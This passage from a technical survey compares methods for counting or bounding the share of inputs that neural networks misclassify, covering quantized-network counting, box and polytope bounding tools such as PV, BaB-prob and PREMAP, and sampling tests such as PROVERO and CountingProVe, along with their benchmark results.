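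Their main change was to store each "at least k of n" condition directly instead of translating each neuron into clauses. That translation can produce a formula with millions of variables from a binarized network of a few hundred neurons. For each condition, their solver records how many statements are already true and how many are undecided. In the three-input example above, suppose that x1 is 0 and x2 is 1. Only one statement can still be true, so the solver immediately sets the neuron's output to 0. The solver also has a dedicated method for the parity constraints that approximate counting requires.

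The table shows results on robustness problems for binarized networks. The existence queries have no counterexamples, so answering them requires a proof.

| | Existence queries | Counting queries |
|---|---|---|
| Answered with a checked proof, new method | 99 percent | 86 percent |
| Answered with a checked proof, best earlier method | 62 percent | 4 percent |
| Speedup | 9 times | 218 times |

Counting is still the harder task for the new method, but the gap is much smaller than before. The proofs also helped the developers find and fix an error in their solver, after the checker rejected one of its results. A checked count is still approximate. The proof rules out mistakes in the solver's reasoning, but there is still a small chance that the random constraints lead to an estimate outside the tolerance.

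### Counting in 8-bit networks

VerQ2, which Downing and colleagues presented in 2024, extends counting to networks with more than one bit per value, such as the 8-bit networks common in small devices. It converts every fixed-point number to an integer, so that 2.75 in a format with four bits after the binary point becomes 44. It then uses symbolic execution, a technique from program analysis that follows every possible path through a program:

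1. For each neuron, VerQ2 considers three cases: the output is zero, it is clipped at the largest value that the format allows, or it lies in between.
2. VerQ2 adds the condition for each case to the conditions collected so far and asks a solver whether any input meets them all. If none does, it abandons the path.
3. At the end of each remaining path, it adds the condition that the network's answer is correct, and a model counter computes how many inputs meet all the conditions.
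4. It adds up the counts from all the paths and divides the total by the number of inputs in the region.

Rounding is part of the conditions. If s is an exact sum with d surplus bits, the rounded value is the one whole number v for which

2^d·v − 2^(d−1) ≤ s < 2^d·v + 2^(d−1)

Exactly one v satisfies this for each s, so the extra variable doesn't distort the count.

At t = 1.1, the real-number version of the two-input network from the previous section makes no errors, but the quantized version misclassifies four of the 81 inputs that the device can read, all with x1 = 1 and with x2 equal to 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 or 0.875. At these points, both neurons' outputs lie exactly halfway between two values that the device can store, and the device rounds both up.

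The two Parkinson's networks from the first section were among those that Downing and colleagues analyzed with VerQ2. Network A, with one hidden layer of 60 neurons, made far fewer errors in the example region, but network B, with two layers of 15, did better on average. B also has the higher accuracy and the better worst case:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test data | 84.2 percent | 89.5 percent |
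| Correct share in the example region | 98.9 percent | 74.9 percent |
| Average correct share over 11 regions | 90.4 percent | 95.4 percent |
| Correct share in the worst region | 42.7 percent | 74.9 percent |

The example region is B's worst, since B's share is no lower in any other region. A's worst region is much worse, with more than half of the inputs misclassified. But eleven regions are a small sample, so even these figures don't settle which network is more robust overall.

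The example region has only 1,089 inputs, few enough to run the network on each one. Symbolic counting becomes useful when more measurements vary. With 33 values each, five measurements give about 39 million inputs, and all 22 give a 34-digit number. Downing and colleagues report that VerQ2 performed better than sampling methods, including PROVERO, in their experiments. But those experiments used small networks, and the number of paths can grow as fast as 3 to the power of the number of neurons.

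### Why the same encodings fail at full precision

A 32-bit network also has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle a tool could translate it into a logical formula and count the solutions, but the formula would be enormous. Multiplying by a weight of 1 or −1 requires at most a "not", whereas multiplying two floating-point numbers with 24 significant binary digits each takes up to 576 one-bit products, followed by additions and rounding. An ACAS Xu network, which is tiny by current standards, performs about 13,000 multiplications for every input.

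Decision diagrams also lose their main advantage, their small size, when the weights are full-precision. They stay small for binarized networks because only the number of true statements matters, and n statements allow just n + 1 different totals. But with weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the 16 combinations of four bits all have different sums, so the diagram can't merge any of them. Trained full-precision weights have much the same effect, and the number of different partial sums can double with every input.

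Existence verifiers avoid these problems by treating the network's values as real numbers, which turns each layer into a few linear inequalities. This doesn't make counting easier, because over the real numbers, a ReLU network that misclassifies any input in the box misclassifies infinitely many. The tool has to measure their volume or probability instead.

Binarizing the network first doesn't help either, because it generally doesn't preserve the violations, as Marzari and colleagues point out. For the original network, a tool can compute guaranteed bounds on the violation rate or estimate it from random samples.

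## Which methods bound the share of misclassified inputs with certainty?

A tool can bound the violation rate with certainty by dividing the region into parts and trying to prove that the network classifies each part entirely correctly or entirely wrongly. The share of inputs in the parts proved wrong is a lower bound on the violation rate. Adding the share in the undecided parts gives an upper bound.

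The methods differ mainly in the shape of the parts they divide the input space into. Boxes are easy to measure but fit the boundary between correct and misclassified inputs badly. Polytopes can follow this boundary exactly, but their volume is hard to compute when the network has many input dimensions.

### Halving the region until every part is uniform

The exact counter that Marzari and colleagues published alongside their hardness proof runs an existence verifier up to twice on each box:

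1. The verifier searches the box for a misclassified input. If it proves that there is none, the box adds nothing to the count.
2. Otherwise, the verifier searches for a correctly classified input. If there is none, the whole box counts as misclassified.
3. If the box contains inputs of both kinds, the counter halves it and starts again with each half.

Any complete existence verifier can run these searches, so the counter gets faster as verifiers improve. An incomplete verifier can make the count too high.

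In the two-input network at t = 0.75, parts of the boundary follow the slanted lines x1 + x2 = 1.75 and x1 − x2 = 0.75. No finite set of boxes can fit a slanted line exactly, so over the real numbers the halving would never end. On a grid it ends because a box eventually shrinks to a single grid point.

The counter took 196 to 234 minutes on each of three networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. On similar networks with five or ten inputs, and on ACAS Xu networks, it did not produce an answer within the 24-hour limit. Halving each of five inputs 12 times creates up to 2^60 boxes.

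*Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, 2023) sped up exact counting with a tool called ProVe_SLR. The tool replaces the two searches with linear lower and upper bounds on the network's output and processes many boxes at once on a GPU. It measured the violation rates of three ACAS Xu networks in about 5 to 12 hours, while a version with interval bounds and no parallel processing took more than 24 hours on each. ProVe_SLR can't fit a slanted boundary either, so its rates are exact only down to the size of its smallest boxes.

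The network with the most inputs in these tests steers a robot and has 13 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons. ProVe_SLR took 5 hours and 41 minutes to find that the network violated a safety property on 22.13 percent of the input region being checked. Thirteen inputs would normally be far too many for this approach, but the region may be narrow in most directions. The property for similar robots with nine inputs lets seven of those inputs vary by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

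Methods that give certainty can detect violations that random sampling misses. In another test, on a small network with three inputs, a million random samples contained no violations, while ProVe_SLR found a violation rate of 0.00012 percent. At that rate, a million random samples contain 1.2 violations on average, and about 30 percent of sets of that size contain none.

### PV: bounds that tighten as the tool runs

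Boetius and colleagues call their tool PV, for "probabilistic verification". It doesn't wait until every box is uniform, but reports bounds on the violation rate throughout its run:

1. PV starts with the whole region as one undecided box, so the violation rate lies between 0 and 1.
2. It selects the undecided boxes with the highest probability and computes lower and upper bounds on the margin in each.
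3. If the lower bound is not negative, the box contains no misclassified input, and PV subtracts its probability from the upper bound on the violation rate.
4. If the upper bound is negative, the whole box is misclassified, and PV adds its probability to the lower bound on the violation rate.
5. PV splits the remaining boxes and returns to step 2.

The table shows this procedure on the two-input network at t = 0.75, with interval bounds and square boxes. The true violation rate is 9/64, or 14.1 percent.

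| Area of the smallest boxes | Undecided boxes | Violation rate between |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 0 and 50 percent |
| 1/16 | 4 | 0 and 25 percent |
| 1/64 | 16 | 0 and 25 percent |
| 1/256 | 32 | 7.0 and 19.5 percent |
| 1/1,024 | 64 | 10.5 and 16.8 percent |

With the input region split into four squares, interval bounds prove that the network classifies the left half correctly and leave the right half undecided. With sixteen squares, they prove that it classifies everything up to x1 = 0.75 correctly. The next round of splitting decides nothing more, and the round after that is the first to prove that some squares are entirely misclassified.

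PV normally uses CROWN's linear bounds, which can decide larger boxes than interval bounds can. For example, both neurons are on throughout the box with x1 between 0.75 and 0.875 and x2 between 0.375 and 0.5, so linear bounds give the exact margin, 1.75 − 2·x1, which is never negative there. Interval bounds give a minimum margin of −0.125, so they can't decide this box.

Even with tighter bounds, boxes on the boundary stay undecided however small they are. In the last two rows of the table, halving the side of the boxes halves the gap between the bounds but doubles the number of undecided boxes. With n inputs, each halving typically multiplies the number of undecided boxes by 2^(n−1), which is 16 for five inputs and a 236-digit number for a 784-pixel image.

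Boetius and colleagues prove that PV's bounds are always valid and that they converge to the true probability, provided that ties have probability zero and PV keeps splitting along every input. PV's fastest rule for choosing which input to split doesn't guarantee that it keeps splitting along every input, but a variant that regularly splits the longest side does and is about as fast. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and PV doesn't account for rounding errors when it adds up probabilities.

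### PV on aircraft networks and census data

PV and ProVe_SLR measured the same ACAS Xu property. It requires that if the intruder is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" never gets the highest score, which marks the worst advice. All numbers except the times are percentages of the region that violate the property.

| Network | PV after 10 seconds | PV after 1 minute | PV after 1 hour | ProVe_SLR | ProVe_SLR's time |
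|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17 to 2.92 | 0.61 to 2.26 | 1.12 to 1.75 | 1.43 | 8 h 46 min |
| 4,9 | 0.00 to 3.31 | 0.00 to 1.55 | 0.08 to 0.29 | 0.15 | 12 h 21 min |
| 5,8 | 0.90 to 4.13 | 1.55 to 3.10 | 1.97 to 2.57 | 2.20 | 4 h 35 min |

PV ran on an older desktop computer without a GPU, while ProVe_SLR's developers measured its times on a faster machine with one. ProVe_SLR's values all lie within PV's bounds, so the two sets of results support each other. Within ten seconds, PV shows that network 5,8 violates the property more than 0.9 percent of the time. But when the rate is very low, as for network 4,9, PV's lower bound can still round to zero after a minute, so an attack or an existence verifier may be better for showing that a violation exists.

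PV works with any input distribution that has a formula for the probability of a box. For correlated normal inputs, PV adds a linear layer before the network to turn independent inputs into correlated ones. It can also compare several probabilities, for example to check whether a network approves applicants from a disadvantaged group at least 80 percent as often as other applicants.

Boetius and colleagues tested such fairness questions on networks that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. With a network of ten neurons, PV needed less than 30 minutes for up to seven inputs but more than an hour for eight. By contrast, with four inputs, the running time hardly changed between 10 and 10,000 neurons, although the larger networks were no better at the task and may not have had more complicated boundaries. For up to three inputs, running the network on every possible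 combination of input values was faster than using PV.

### One polytope for each path

A tool that divides the square into the four triangles defined by the on/off patterns, as star sets do, can handle the slanted boundary of the two-input network.

SpaceScanner, which Converse and colleagues introduced in 2020, finds such pieces with concolic execution, a technique from program testing. It runs the network on a specific input and records the conditions that put each neuron in its state. These conditions describe a polytope of inputs that follow the same path through the network. SpaceScanner then changes one condition and solves for an input that meets the new set, which leads to another path. It adds up the probabilities of the polytopes to get sound bounds.

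The number of paths makes this slow. Converse and colleagues measured how often an ACAS Xu network changes its advice when two of its five inputs vary by up to 5 percent of their range. Their tool, SpaceScanner, took an average of 33 minutes per problem. Boetius and colleagues repeated the experiment with PV, which took 21 seconds on average and 209 seconds at most over 125 problems. SpaceScanner's code isn't public, so they compared PV's times with the published ones, which came from better hardware. They also had to choose their own starting inputs at random. These differences are unlikely to explain a factor of almost 100, but the experiment varied only two inputs, a case in which boxes work well.

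QuantifyML, a tool from 2021, converts a trained model into a C program and uses a program checker to translate the program into a logical formula. A model counter then counts the inputs that lead to each answer. The count is certain if the counter is exact, but the formulas quickly become enormous for full-precision networks.

ProbStars (2023) attach a normal distribution to the coefficients of a star set, the exact representation that NNV uses. After the last layer, the tool computes the probability of every set that violates the property. It can save time by dropping sets whose probability is below a chosen limit. The dropped probability appears as a gap between the lower and upper bounds. The method works only for ReLU networks.

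### Probabilistic hulls: choosing where to cut

A tool can also keep the simple boxes but cut them at better places than the midpoint. On the two-input network at t = 0.75, a single cut at x1 = 0.88 lets linear bounds prove that everything to its right, 12 percent of the square, is misclassified. Halving can cut x1 only at 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, so it needs several cuts to get close to 0.88.

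Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use random samples to find such cuts. Their tool repeats these steps:

1. It takes the undecided box with the highest probability and runs the network on random inputs from it.
2. If it finds both safe and unsafe inputs, it draws more samples and mostly keeps those whose outputs are close to the limit between safe and unsafe.
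3. It fits a regression tree to the samples. This standard statistical method repeatedly picks the cut that best separates high values from low ones, so the cuts tend to follow the boundary.
4. It uses CROWN to check whether each resulting box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe.

The samples only determine where to cut, and CROWN proves the result for each box, so the bounds are certain even if the samples are misleading. Li and colleagues call the boxes "probabilistic hulls". They assume normally distributed inputs and align the boxes with the distribution, so each box's probability has a simple formula.

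The method was compared with ProbStars on ACAS Xu and on a controller for landing a rocket. "Undecided" is the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the probability that the network behaves safely.

| Problems | Undecided, hulls | Undecided, ProbStars | Time, hulls | Time, ProbStars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, nine networks with five inputs | 1.5 to 7.6 percent | 4.6 to 12.0 percent | 47 to 386 s | 145 to 747 s |
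| Rocket lander, four problems with nine inputs | 7.9 to 65.2 percent | 35.7 to 83.2 percent | 13 to 34 s | 117 to 225 s |

The hull method had the smaller gap and the shorter time on every problem in the table. Part of its speed comes from the GPU, which ProbStars can't use. Li and colleagues also chose the hull method's settings by testing them on one problem from each group. The rocket results show a limit of the method, since bounds that leave 65 percent of the probability undecided give very little information about the network.

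Li and colleagues also report that branch and bound exceeded two hours on all nine ACAS Xu networks. They credit this baseline to Boetius and colleagues, but the version they ran always halves the longest side of a box, while PV normally uses a better rule. The experiment shows that well-placed cuts are better than always halving the longest side, but not that the hull method is faster than PV.

The hull method also did better than plain halving on networks with the smooth activation function tanh, which ProbStars can't handle. After at most 30 minutes, the hull method left 1.4 to 7.8 percent of the probability undecided, while plain halving left 1.6 to 23.2 percent.

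### PROVEN and BaB-prob: bounds for images

Cutting the region into boxes is impractical for images because they have too many input dimensions. PROVEN (Weng et al., 2019) instead computes one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound on the margin for the whole region, then calculates how often each is positive or negative.

For the two-input network at t = 0.75, these bounds are

0.25 − x1 ≤ m(x) ≤ 1.75 − 2·x1

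The lower bound proves that the network is correct wherever x1 is at most 0.25, and the upper bound proves that it is wrong wherever x1 is above 0.875, so the violation rate is between 12.5 and 75 percent. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, any linear function of them does too, and the corresponding probabilities are easy to compute even for thousands of inputs. But PROVEN cannot tighten an inconclusive result.

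Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, added neuron splitting. BaB-prob fixes an unstable neuron as on or off, computes new linear bounds for each case, and adds up the probabilities. It then continues with the case that has the largest gap between its bounds. On the two-input network, this gives:

| Neurons split | Proved correct | Proved misclassified | Violation rate between |
|---|---|---|---|
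| none | 25 percent | 12.5 percent | 12.5 and 75 percent |
| h1 | 62.5 percent | 13.3 percent | 13.3 and 37.5 percent |
| h1 and h2 | 85.9 percent | 14.1 percent | 14.1 percent exactly |

Two levels of splits give the exact answer here, while boxes can only approach it. In theory, BaB-prob always finishes because the number of neurons is finite.

Wang and Tsiotras tested two rules for choosing which neuron to split. The first works through the layers in order, so the linear description of the neuron it splits is always exact. It did better on most fully connected image classifiers. The second uses the BaBSR score from existence verification but skips neurons whose state the linear bounds describe too loosely. On convolutional networks, the second rule did better and sometimes needed a hundredth as many splits as the first.

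They compared both versions with PV and their reimplementation of PROVEN on problems adapted from the 2025 competition. The tools had 120 seconds to decide whether a network keeps the required output with at least 95 percent probability when normally distributed noise disturbs its input. The table shows the share of problems each tool solved.

| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, layer order | BaB-prob, BaBSR |
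|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% | 48% |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% | 82% |
| cersyve (control) | 2 to 5 | 0% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99% | 100% |
| CORA (images) | 784 to 3,072 | 19% | 17% | 59% | 34% |
| ReLUSplitter, handwritten digits | 784 | 19% | 19% | 100% | 96% |
| ReLUSplitter, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 77% | 47% | 80% | 93% |
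| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 52% | 57% |

PV does better than BaB-prob on ACAS Xu and LinearizeNN, which have only four or five inputs. BaB-prob does better on all the others, including the cersyve networks, even though they also have few inputs. PV may do better with other settings, because Wang and Tsiotras let it process only four or eight boxes at a time, and it is designed to process many more.

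The CIFAR-100 result is weaker evidence for the value of splitting than it seems. PROVEN solved 49 percent of these problems in an average of 0.17 seconds without splitting, so the best version of BaB-prob added only 8 percentage points. Wang and Tsiotras had also doubled the size of the perturbations in this benchmark because the original problems were too easy.

### Why BaB-prob's reported results are only probably sound

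BaB-prob's bounds are certain in theory but not in its experiments. After several splits, each case is a polytope with one inequality for every fixed neuron and another for the margin. The polytope's probability has no simple formula, and computing it accurately in thousands of dimensions takes too long, so Wang and Tsiotras estimate it from 100,000 random samples (Monte Carlo estimation).

The calculated confidence in the final answer was above 99.99 percent for more than 99.5 percent of the problems solved. Answers with lower confidence when time ran out still counted as successes. The confidence levels are approximate because the calculation uses estimated probabilities instead of the true ones and doesn't correct for the tool repeatedly checking its total and stopping once it crosses the threshold. Stopping this way makes a chance error more likely.

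This makes the comparison with PV somewhat unequal. PV works with boxes because their probabilities have formulas, and Boetius and colleagues say the main obstacle to splitting neurons is the computation needed to integrate over other shapes. BaB-prob removes that obstacle by allowing a small chance of error.

### PREMAP: describing the correct inputs

PROVEN and BaB-prob return a probability or a yes-or-no answer, while *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) returns an approximation of the preimage of a chosen network output, meaning the set of all inputs that lead to it. A user can inspect this approximation or measure it to bound the violation rate.

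PREMAP starts with the same linear bounds as PROVEN and uses them to approximate the preimage of the correct answer, which is the set of correctly classified inputs. In the two-input network at t = 0.75, the lower bound 0.25 − x1 shows that every input in the strip with x1 up to 0.25 is classified correctly. This strip is an under-approximation because it leaves out some correctly classified inputs. The upper bound gives an over-approximation, the part of the square with x1 up to 0.875, which contains every correctly classified input and some misclassified ones.

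PREMAP then splits the region by inputs or by neurons and computes a new polytope for each part. These polytopes don't overlap, so their volumes can be summed. The set of polytopes is valid no matter when the user stops the tool.

Existence verifiers make the same kinds of choices, but with a different aim. They try to raise the bound at the worst point of the region. PREMAP tries to make the bound positive over as much of the region as possible, even if it stays very negative in one corner. This affects three choices:

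- It adjusts the slopes and multipliers of the linear bounds to increase the estimated volume of the polytope, and not the lowest value of the bound.
- When it splits an input, it tries each candidate and keeps the one that increases the volume most.
- When it splits a neuron, it prefers one that is on for about half of the sampled inputs, so that the two parts are of similar size.

The tool's current rule for choosing inputs reaches the same precision as an earlier version's rule in about half the computing time. Adding multipliers for the neuron splits, as β-CROWN does, improved precision by up to 58.6 percent on a handwritten-digit task.

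PREMAP uses random samples to estimate volumes during the search, but these estimates affect only which part it splits next. Every input in the under-approximation is certain to be classified correctly. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method for checking whether at least a given share of the region has the required answer is sound and complete. A guaranteed percentage also requires the exact volume of the polytopes, which is practical to compute only up to about ten dimensions (see the previous section). If the volume is only estimated, the percentage is not guaranteed, even though the polytopes still contain only correctly classified inputs.

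### The methods side by side

The last column lists the largest networks in the experiments described above, not the limits of what each method can handle.

| Method | Parts | Guarantee | Largest networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counter | boxes | exact on a grid | 2 inputs, 64 neurons |
| ProVe_SLR | boxes | exact down to its smallest boxes | 13 inputs with 128 neurons; 5 inputs with 300 |
| PV | boxes | certain bounds that tighten over time | 5 inputs with 300 neurons; 4 inputs with 10,000 |
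| SpaceScanner | polytopes | certain bounds | 300 neurons, 2 of 5 inputs varied |
| ProbStars | polytopes | lower and upper bounds, ReLU networks only | 9 inputs with 100 neurons; 5 inputs with 300 |
| Probabilistic hulls | boxes | certain bounds that tighten over time | 9 inputs with 100 neurons; 5 inputs with 300 |
| PROVEN | none, the whole region at once | certain bounds that can't tighten | image classifiers with 3,072 inputs |
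| BaB-prob | polytopes | certain in theory, probably sound as tested | image classifiers with 3,072 inputs |
| PREMAP | polytopes | certain if the volumes are exact | classifiers of handwritten digits |

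## What can random sampling establish about misclassified inputs?

Random sampling can estimate the violation rate of networks far too large for the methods in the previous section. A tool runs the network on random inputs from the region and counts the errors. As with a failed attack, finding no errors doesn't prove that the network is robust.

### How many samples a result needs

If the violation rate is p, the network misclassifies each independent random input with probability p. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed share of errors in n samples can be from p:

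probability of an error larger than η ≤ 2·e^(−2nη²)

For 99 percent confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.01, so n must be at least ln(200)/(2η²).

A network with a violation rate of p or more classifies all n random samples correctly with probability at most (1 − p)^n. This bound falls to 1 percent at about 4.6/p samples.

| Result, with 99 percent confidence | Samples |
|---|---|
| Rate estimated to within 1 percentage point | 26,500 |
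| Rate estimated to within 0.1 percentage points | 2.65 million |
| Rate below one in a thousand, no errors observed | 4,603 |
| Rate below one in a million, no errors observed | 4.6 million |
| Rate below one in a billion, no errors observed | 4.6 billion |

These numbers don't depend on the size of the network or on how many inputs it has, because the calculation uses only whether each answer was right. A larger network only makes each sample take longer to run. Baluta and colleagues measured an average of 0.003 seconds per sample on large photograph classifiers. At that speed, 4,603 samples take 14 seconds and 4.6 billion take 160 days.

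Higher confidence is cheap by comparison. Raising it from 99 to 99.9999 percent only triples the number of samples in the last three rows.

At t = 0.999, the two-input network has a violation rate of 0.05 percent, and about one in ten sets of 4,603 samples contains no errors. From such a set, the tool would correctly report a rate below 0.1 percent, even though the network isn't robust. At t = 1.2, the network is robust, and the tool would give the same report after 4,603 correct samples.

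If a sample is misclassified, the tester can't keep drawing samples until the result looks better, because each extra check is another chance to reach a wrong conclusion. A test that allows one misclassified sample from the start needs about 6,640 samples to show that the misclassification rate is below one in a thousand.

### Multilevel splitting for rare errors

Plain sampling needs about 660 million samples to measure a rate of one in a million to within 10 percent of its value. Multilevel splitting needs far fewer because it breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. The method dates from 1951. Researchers have used it to estimate how often self-driving software fails, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020).

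Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. With their usual settings, it works like this:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs from the region and compute their margins.
2. Keep the tenth of the inputs with the lowest margins. The highest margin among them becomes the current level.
3. Copy the kept inputs until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy by 1,000 small random steps. Reject any step that leaves the region or raises the margin above the level.
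4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares kept at each stage.

On the two-input network at t = 0.999, the exact values would be:

| Margin below | Share of the previous set | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|
| 0.182 | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 0.019 | 10 percent | 1 percent |
| 0.001 | 10 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 0 | 50 percent | 0.05 percent |

Each time misclassified inputs become ten times rarer, the method adds one level, which takes about 10 million more runs of the network. Plain sampling would need ten times as many samples.

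Webb and colleagues first tested the method on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had already shown that 172 of these have counterexamples. Multilevel splitting found counterexamples for all 172, typically in about 3 seconds each. Plain sampling missed 8 of them, even with 10 billion samples per property. Both methods estimated zero for the other 328.

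The largest network they tested was an image classifier with about 2 million parameters. Each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes and agreed with plain sampling wherever errors were common enough to compare the two.

They also tracked a digit classifier while it trained for provable bounds at ε = 0.1. Robustness to changes of up to 0.2 improved, but robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data. A verifier that only checks whether a misclassified input exists might have reported "not robust" throughout.

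A positive estimate comes with misclassified inputs, so it proves that the network isn't robust. An estimate of zero means only that the running product fell below a cutoff chosen by the user. In the training experiment, this cutoff was e^−250, or about 10^−109, far too low for plain sampling to check.

The estimates also have no stated confidence level. They are unbiased only if the random steps spread the copies properly over all inputs whose margin is below the current level. Suppose a tiny pocket of misclassified inputs is surrounded by inputs with high margins, and another part of the region has lower but still positive margins. The first selection would probably discard every sample near the pocket, and small steps might never lead back to it. Repeated runs could then give nearly the same wrong estimate.

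### PROVERO: is the rate below a threshold?

PROVERO tests whether the violation rate is below a limit instead of estimating it. The user chooses a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. Baluta and colleagues prove two guarantees:

- If the rate is at most θ, PROVERO answers "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ.
- If the rate is above θ + η, PROVERO answers "no" with probability at least 1 − δ.

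A "yes" therefore rules out only rates above θ + η. In one of the main tests, the threshold θ was 0.01 percent and η was 0.1 percentage points, so a "yes" meant that the rate was at most 0.11 percent, eleven times the threshold.

PROVERO saves samples by trying easy comparisons first. With a threshold of 10 percent, it might test whether the rate is below 15 percent or above 25 percent. If the rate is above 25 percent, PROVERO can answer "no" immediately. Otherwise, it moves the two values closer to the threshold and tries again. It does the same on the other side of the threshold to look for an early "yes". Telling a rate below θ1 from one above θ2 takes

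(√(3·θ1) + √(2·θ2))² ÷ (θ2 − θ1)² × ln(1/δ)

samples, so widely separated values are cheap to compare. PROVERO divides δ among all the comparisons it might make, which keeps the total chance of a wrong answer below the chosen limit. For a threshold of 10 percent, a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points and a true rate of 30 percent, it needs 4,246 samples.

Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO on 33 digit classifiers with 3,010 to 88,500 hidden neurons and five photograph classifiers with 15 to 50 million. It gave a definite answer in more than 95 percent of the digit cases and more than 98 percent of the photograph ones. ERAN, a verifier based on bounds, timed out on all five photograph classifiers. On the digit classifiers, it was inconclusive for more than half of the inputs once pixels could change by more than 0.05. But when ERAN answers "yes", it has ruled out every counterexample, which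 PROVERO can't do.

PROVERO also works on networks that use random numbers when they run. Baluta and colleagues checked one such network, which calculates its own robust radius for each image. At five times that radius, PROVERO's output was still that less than 1 percent of inputs were misclassified.

The PROVERO paper reports that its method needs 27 to 687 times fewer samples than estimating the misclassification rate directly. This comparison overstates the savings because the baseline uses a loose inequality. At a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, the baseline requires 55 million samples, whereas Hoeffding's inequality requires 9.2 million for the same decision.

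In the case with the largest reported saving, PROVERO used 80,424 samples on average, but an even simpler test needs only 10,600. The tester answers "yes" if at most four of those samples fail. An exact calculation shows that this test meets both of PROVERO's guarantees at 99 percent confidence. Starting with easy comparisons is still useful when the true failure rate is far above the threshold, because PROVERO can then stop early.

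### CountingProVe: a bound from random halvings

Marzari and colleagues designed CountingProVe for regions that are too large for their exact counter. It reduces the region to a small box, counts the errors there, and scales up the result:

1. It samples the region and finds the median position of the misclassified inputs along one input dimension.
2. It cuts the region at that median, keeps one side at random and discards the other.
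3. It repeats these steps until the exact counter can handle the remaining box.
4. After s cuts, it takes the misclassified volume in the box as a share of the whole original region, multiplies it by 2^s and divides it by 2^β, where β is a small safety factor.
5. It does all of this t times and reports the smallest result as a lower bound on the violation rate.

Any misclassified input remains after s random choices with probability 2^−s, so multiplying by 2^s gives the true violation rate on average, however badly the tool places the cuts. Dividing the result by 2^β lowers its average to 2^−β times the true rate.

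By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. A single result is therefore too high with probability at most 2^−β. The reported bound is too high only if all t results are, so it is correct with probability at least 1 − 2^(−βt).

Marzari and colleagues used β = 0.02 and t = 350. A single run guarantees almost nothing, because its chance of giving a wrong bound could be as high as 2^−0.02, or 98.6 percent. With all 350 runs, that limit falls to 2^−7, or 0.8 percent, so the bound is correct with more than 99 percent confidence.

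The two-input network at t = 0.75 shows why the placement of the cuts still matters. A cut at x2 = 0.5 leaves half of the errors on each side, so doubling either half gives the correct rate of 14.1 percent. A cut at x1 = 0.9 leaves errors covering 4.1 percent of the square on the left and 10 percent on the right, so doubling gives 8.1 or 20 percent. The average is still correct, but the smallest of many results would be about 8 percent, which is a valid but loose lower bound.

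CountingProVe gets an upper bound by applying the same procedure to the correctly classified inputs and subtracting the result from 100 percent. It took four hours to place the violation rate of ACAS Xu network 2,7 between 2.35 and 5.22 percent.

Plain sampling does much better on the same problem. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, drew a million samples for each network, which took half a second. The table adds the margin of 0.16 percentage points that Hoeffding's inequality gives at 99 percent confidence. All values are percentages of the region.

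| Network | CountingProVe, about 4 hours | Plain sampling, 0.5 seconds | ProVe_SLR, 9 to 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,7 | 2.35 to 5.22 | 2.49 to 2.81 | – |
| 4,3 | 1.30 to 3.61 | 1.28 to 1.60 | 1.43 |
| 4,9 | 0.10 to 2.61 | 0.00 to 0.31 | 0.15 |

The experiments used different computers, but this can't explain a more than 25,000-fold difference in speed. CountingProVe also draws up to three million samples to place each cut, and one such set would be enough to estimate the rate to within 0.1 percentage points.

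For another property, which holds on every network tested, CountingProVe gave upper bounds of 2.26 to 2.88 percent on the violation rate. Plain sampling found no violations in a million samples on three of the same networks, which bounds the rate at 0.0005 percent, so CountingProVe adds nothing useful to plain sampling on these problems.

CountingProVe is also unlikely to help with very rare errors, even though its method comes from counting the solutions of logical formulas, where random guesses may never find a solution. When sampling finds no errors, CountingProVe has to place its cuts at random. Many of the final boxes would then contain no errors, and a single result of zero reduces the lower bound to zero.

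### ε-ProVe: listing regions that are almost entirely safe

A violation rate doesn't show where the errors are. ε-ProVe, which Marzari and colleagues introduced in the paper with the plain-sampling results, returns a list of boxes in which almost every input is safe. It tests each box with 3,500 random samples and lists the box as safe if all the samples are safe, or as unsafe if all are violations. Otherwise, it splits the box and tests both parts, up to 18 splits.

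The guarantee comes from the calculation for samples without errors. If more than 0.5 percent of a box is unsafe, 3,500 samples all miss the unsafe part with probability at most 0.995^3500, or about one in 40 million. Even with 10,000 boxes, the chance of listing any such box as safe is below 0.1 percent. Up to 0.5 percent of each listed box can still be unsafe under this guarantee, so the list doesn't prove that any box is robust.

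Marzari and colleagues checked one list of 252 boxes with an exact counter. Only two boxes contained violations, and the violations covered less than 0.05 percent of each.

The list also provably covers a minimum share of the safe inputs. If the safe part of the region consists of boxes whose sides are at least k times the smallest side ε-ProVe can use, the list covers at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of that part, where d is the number of input dimensions. For k = 10 and d = 5, this minimum is only 33 percent.

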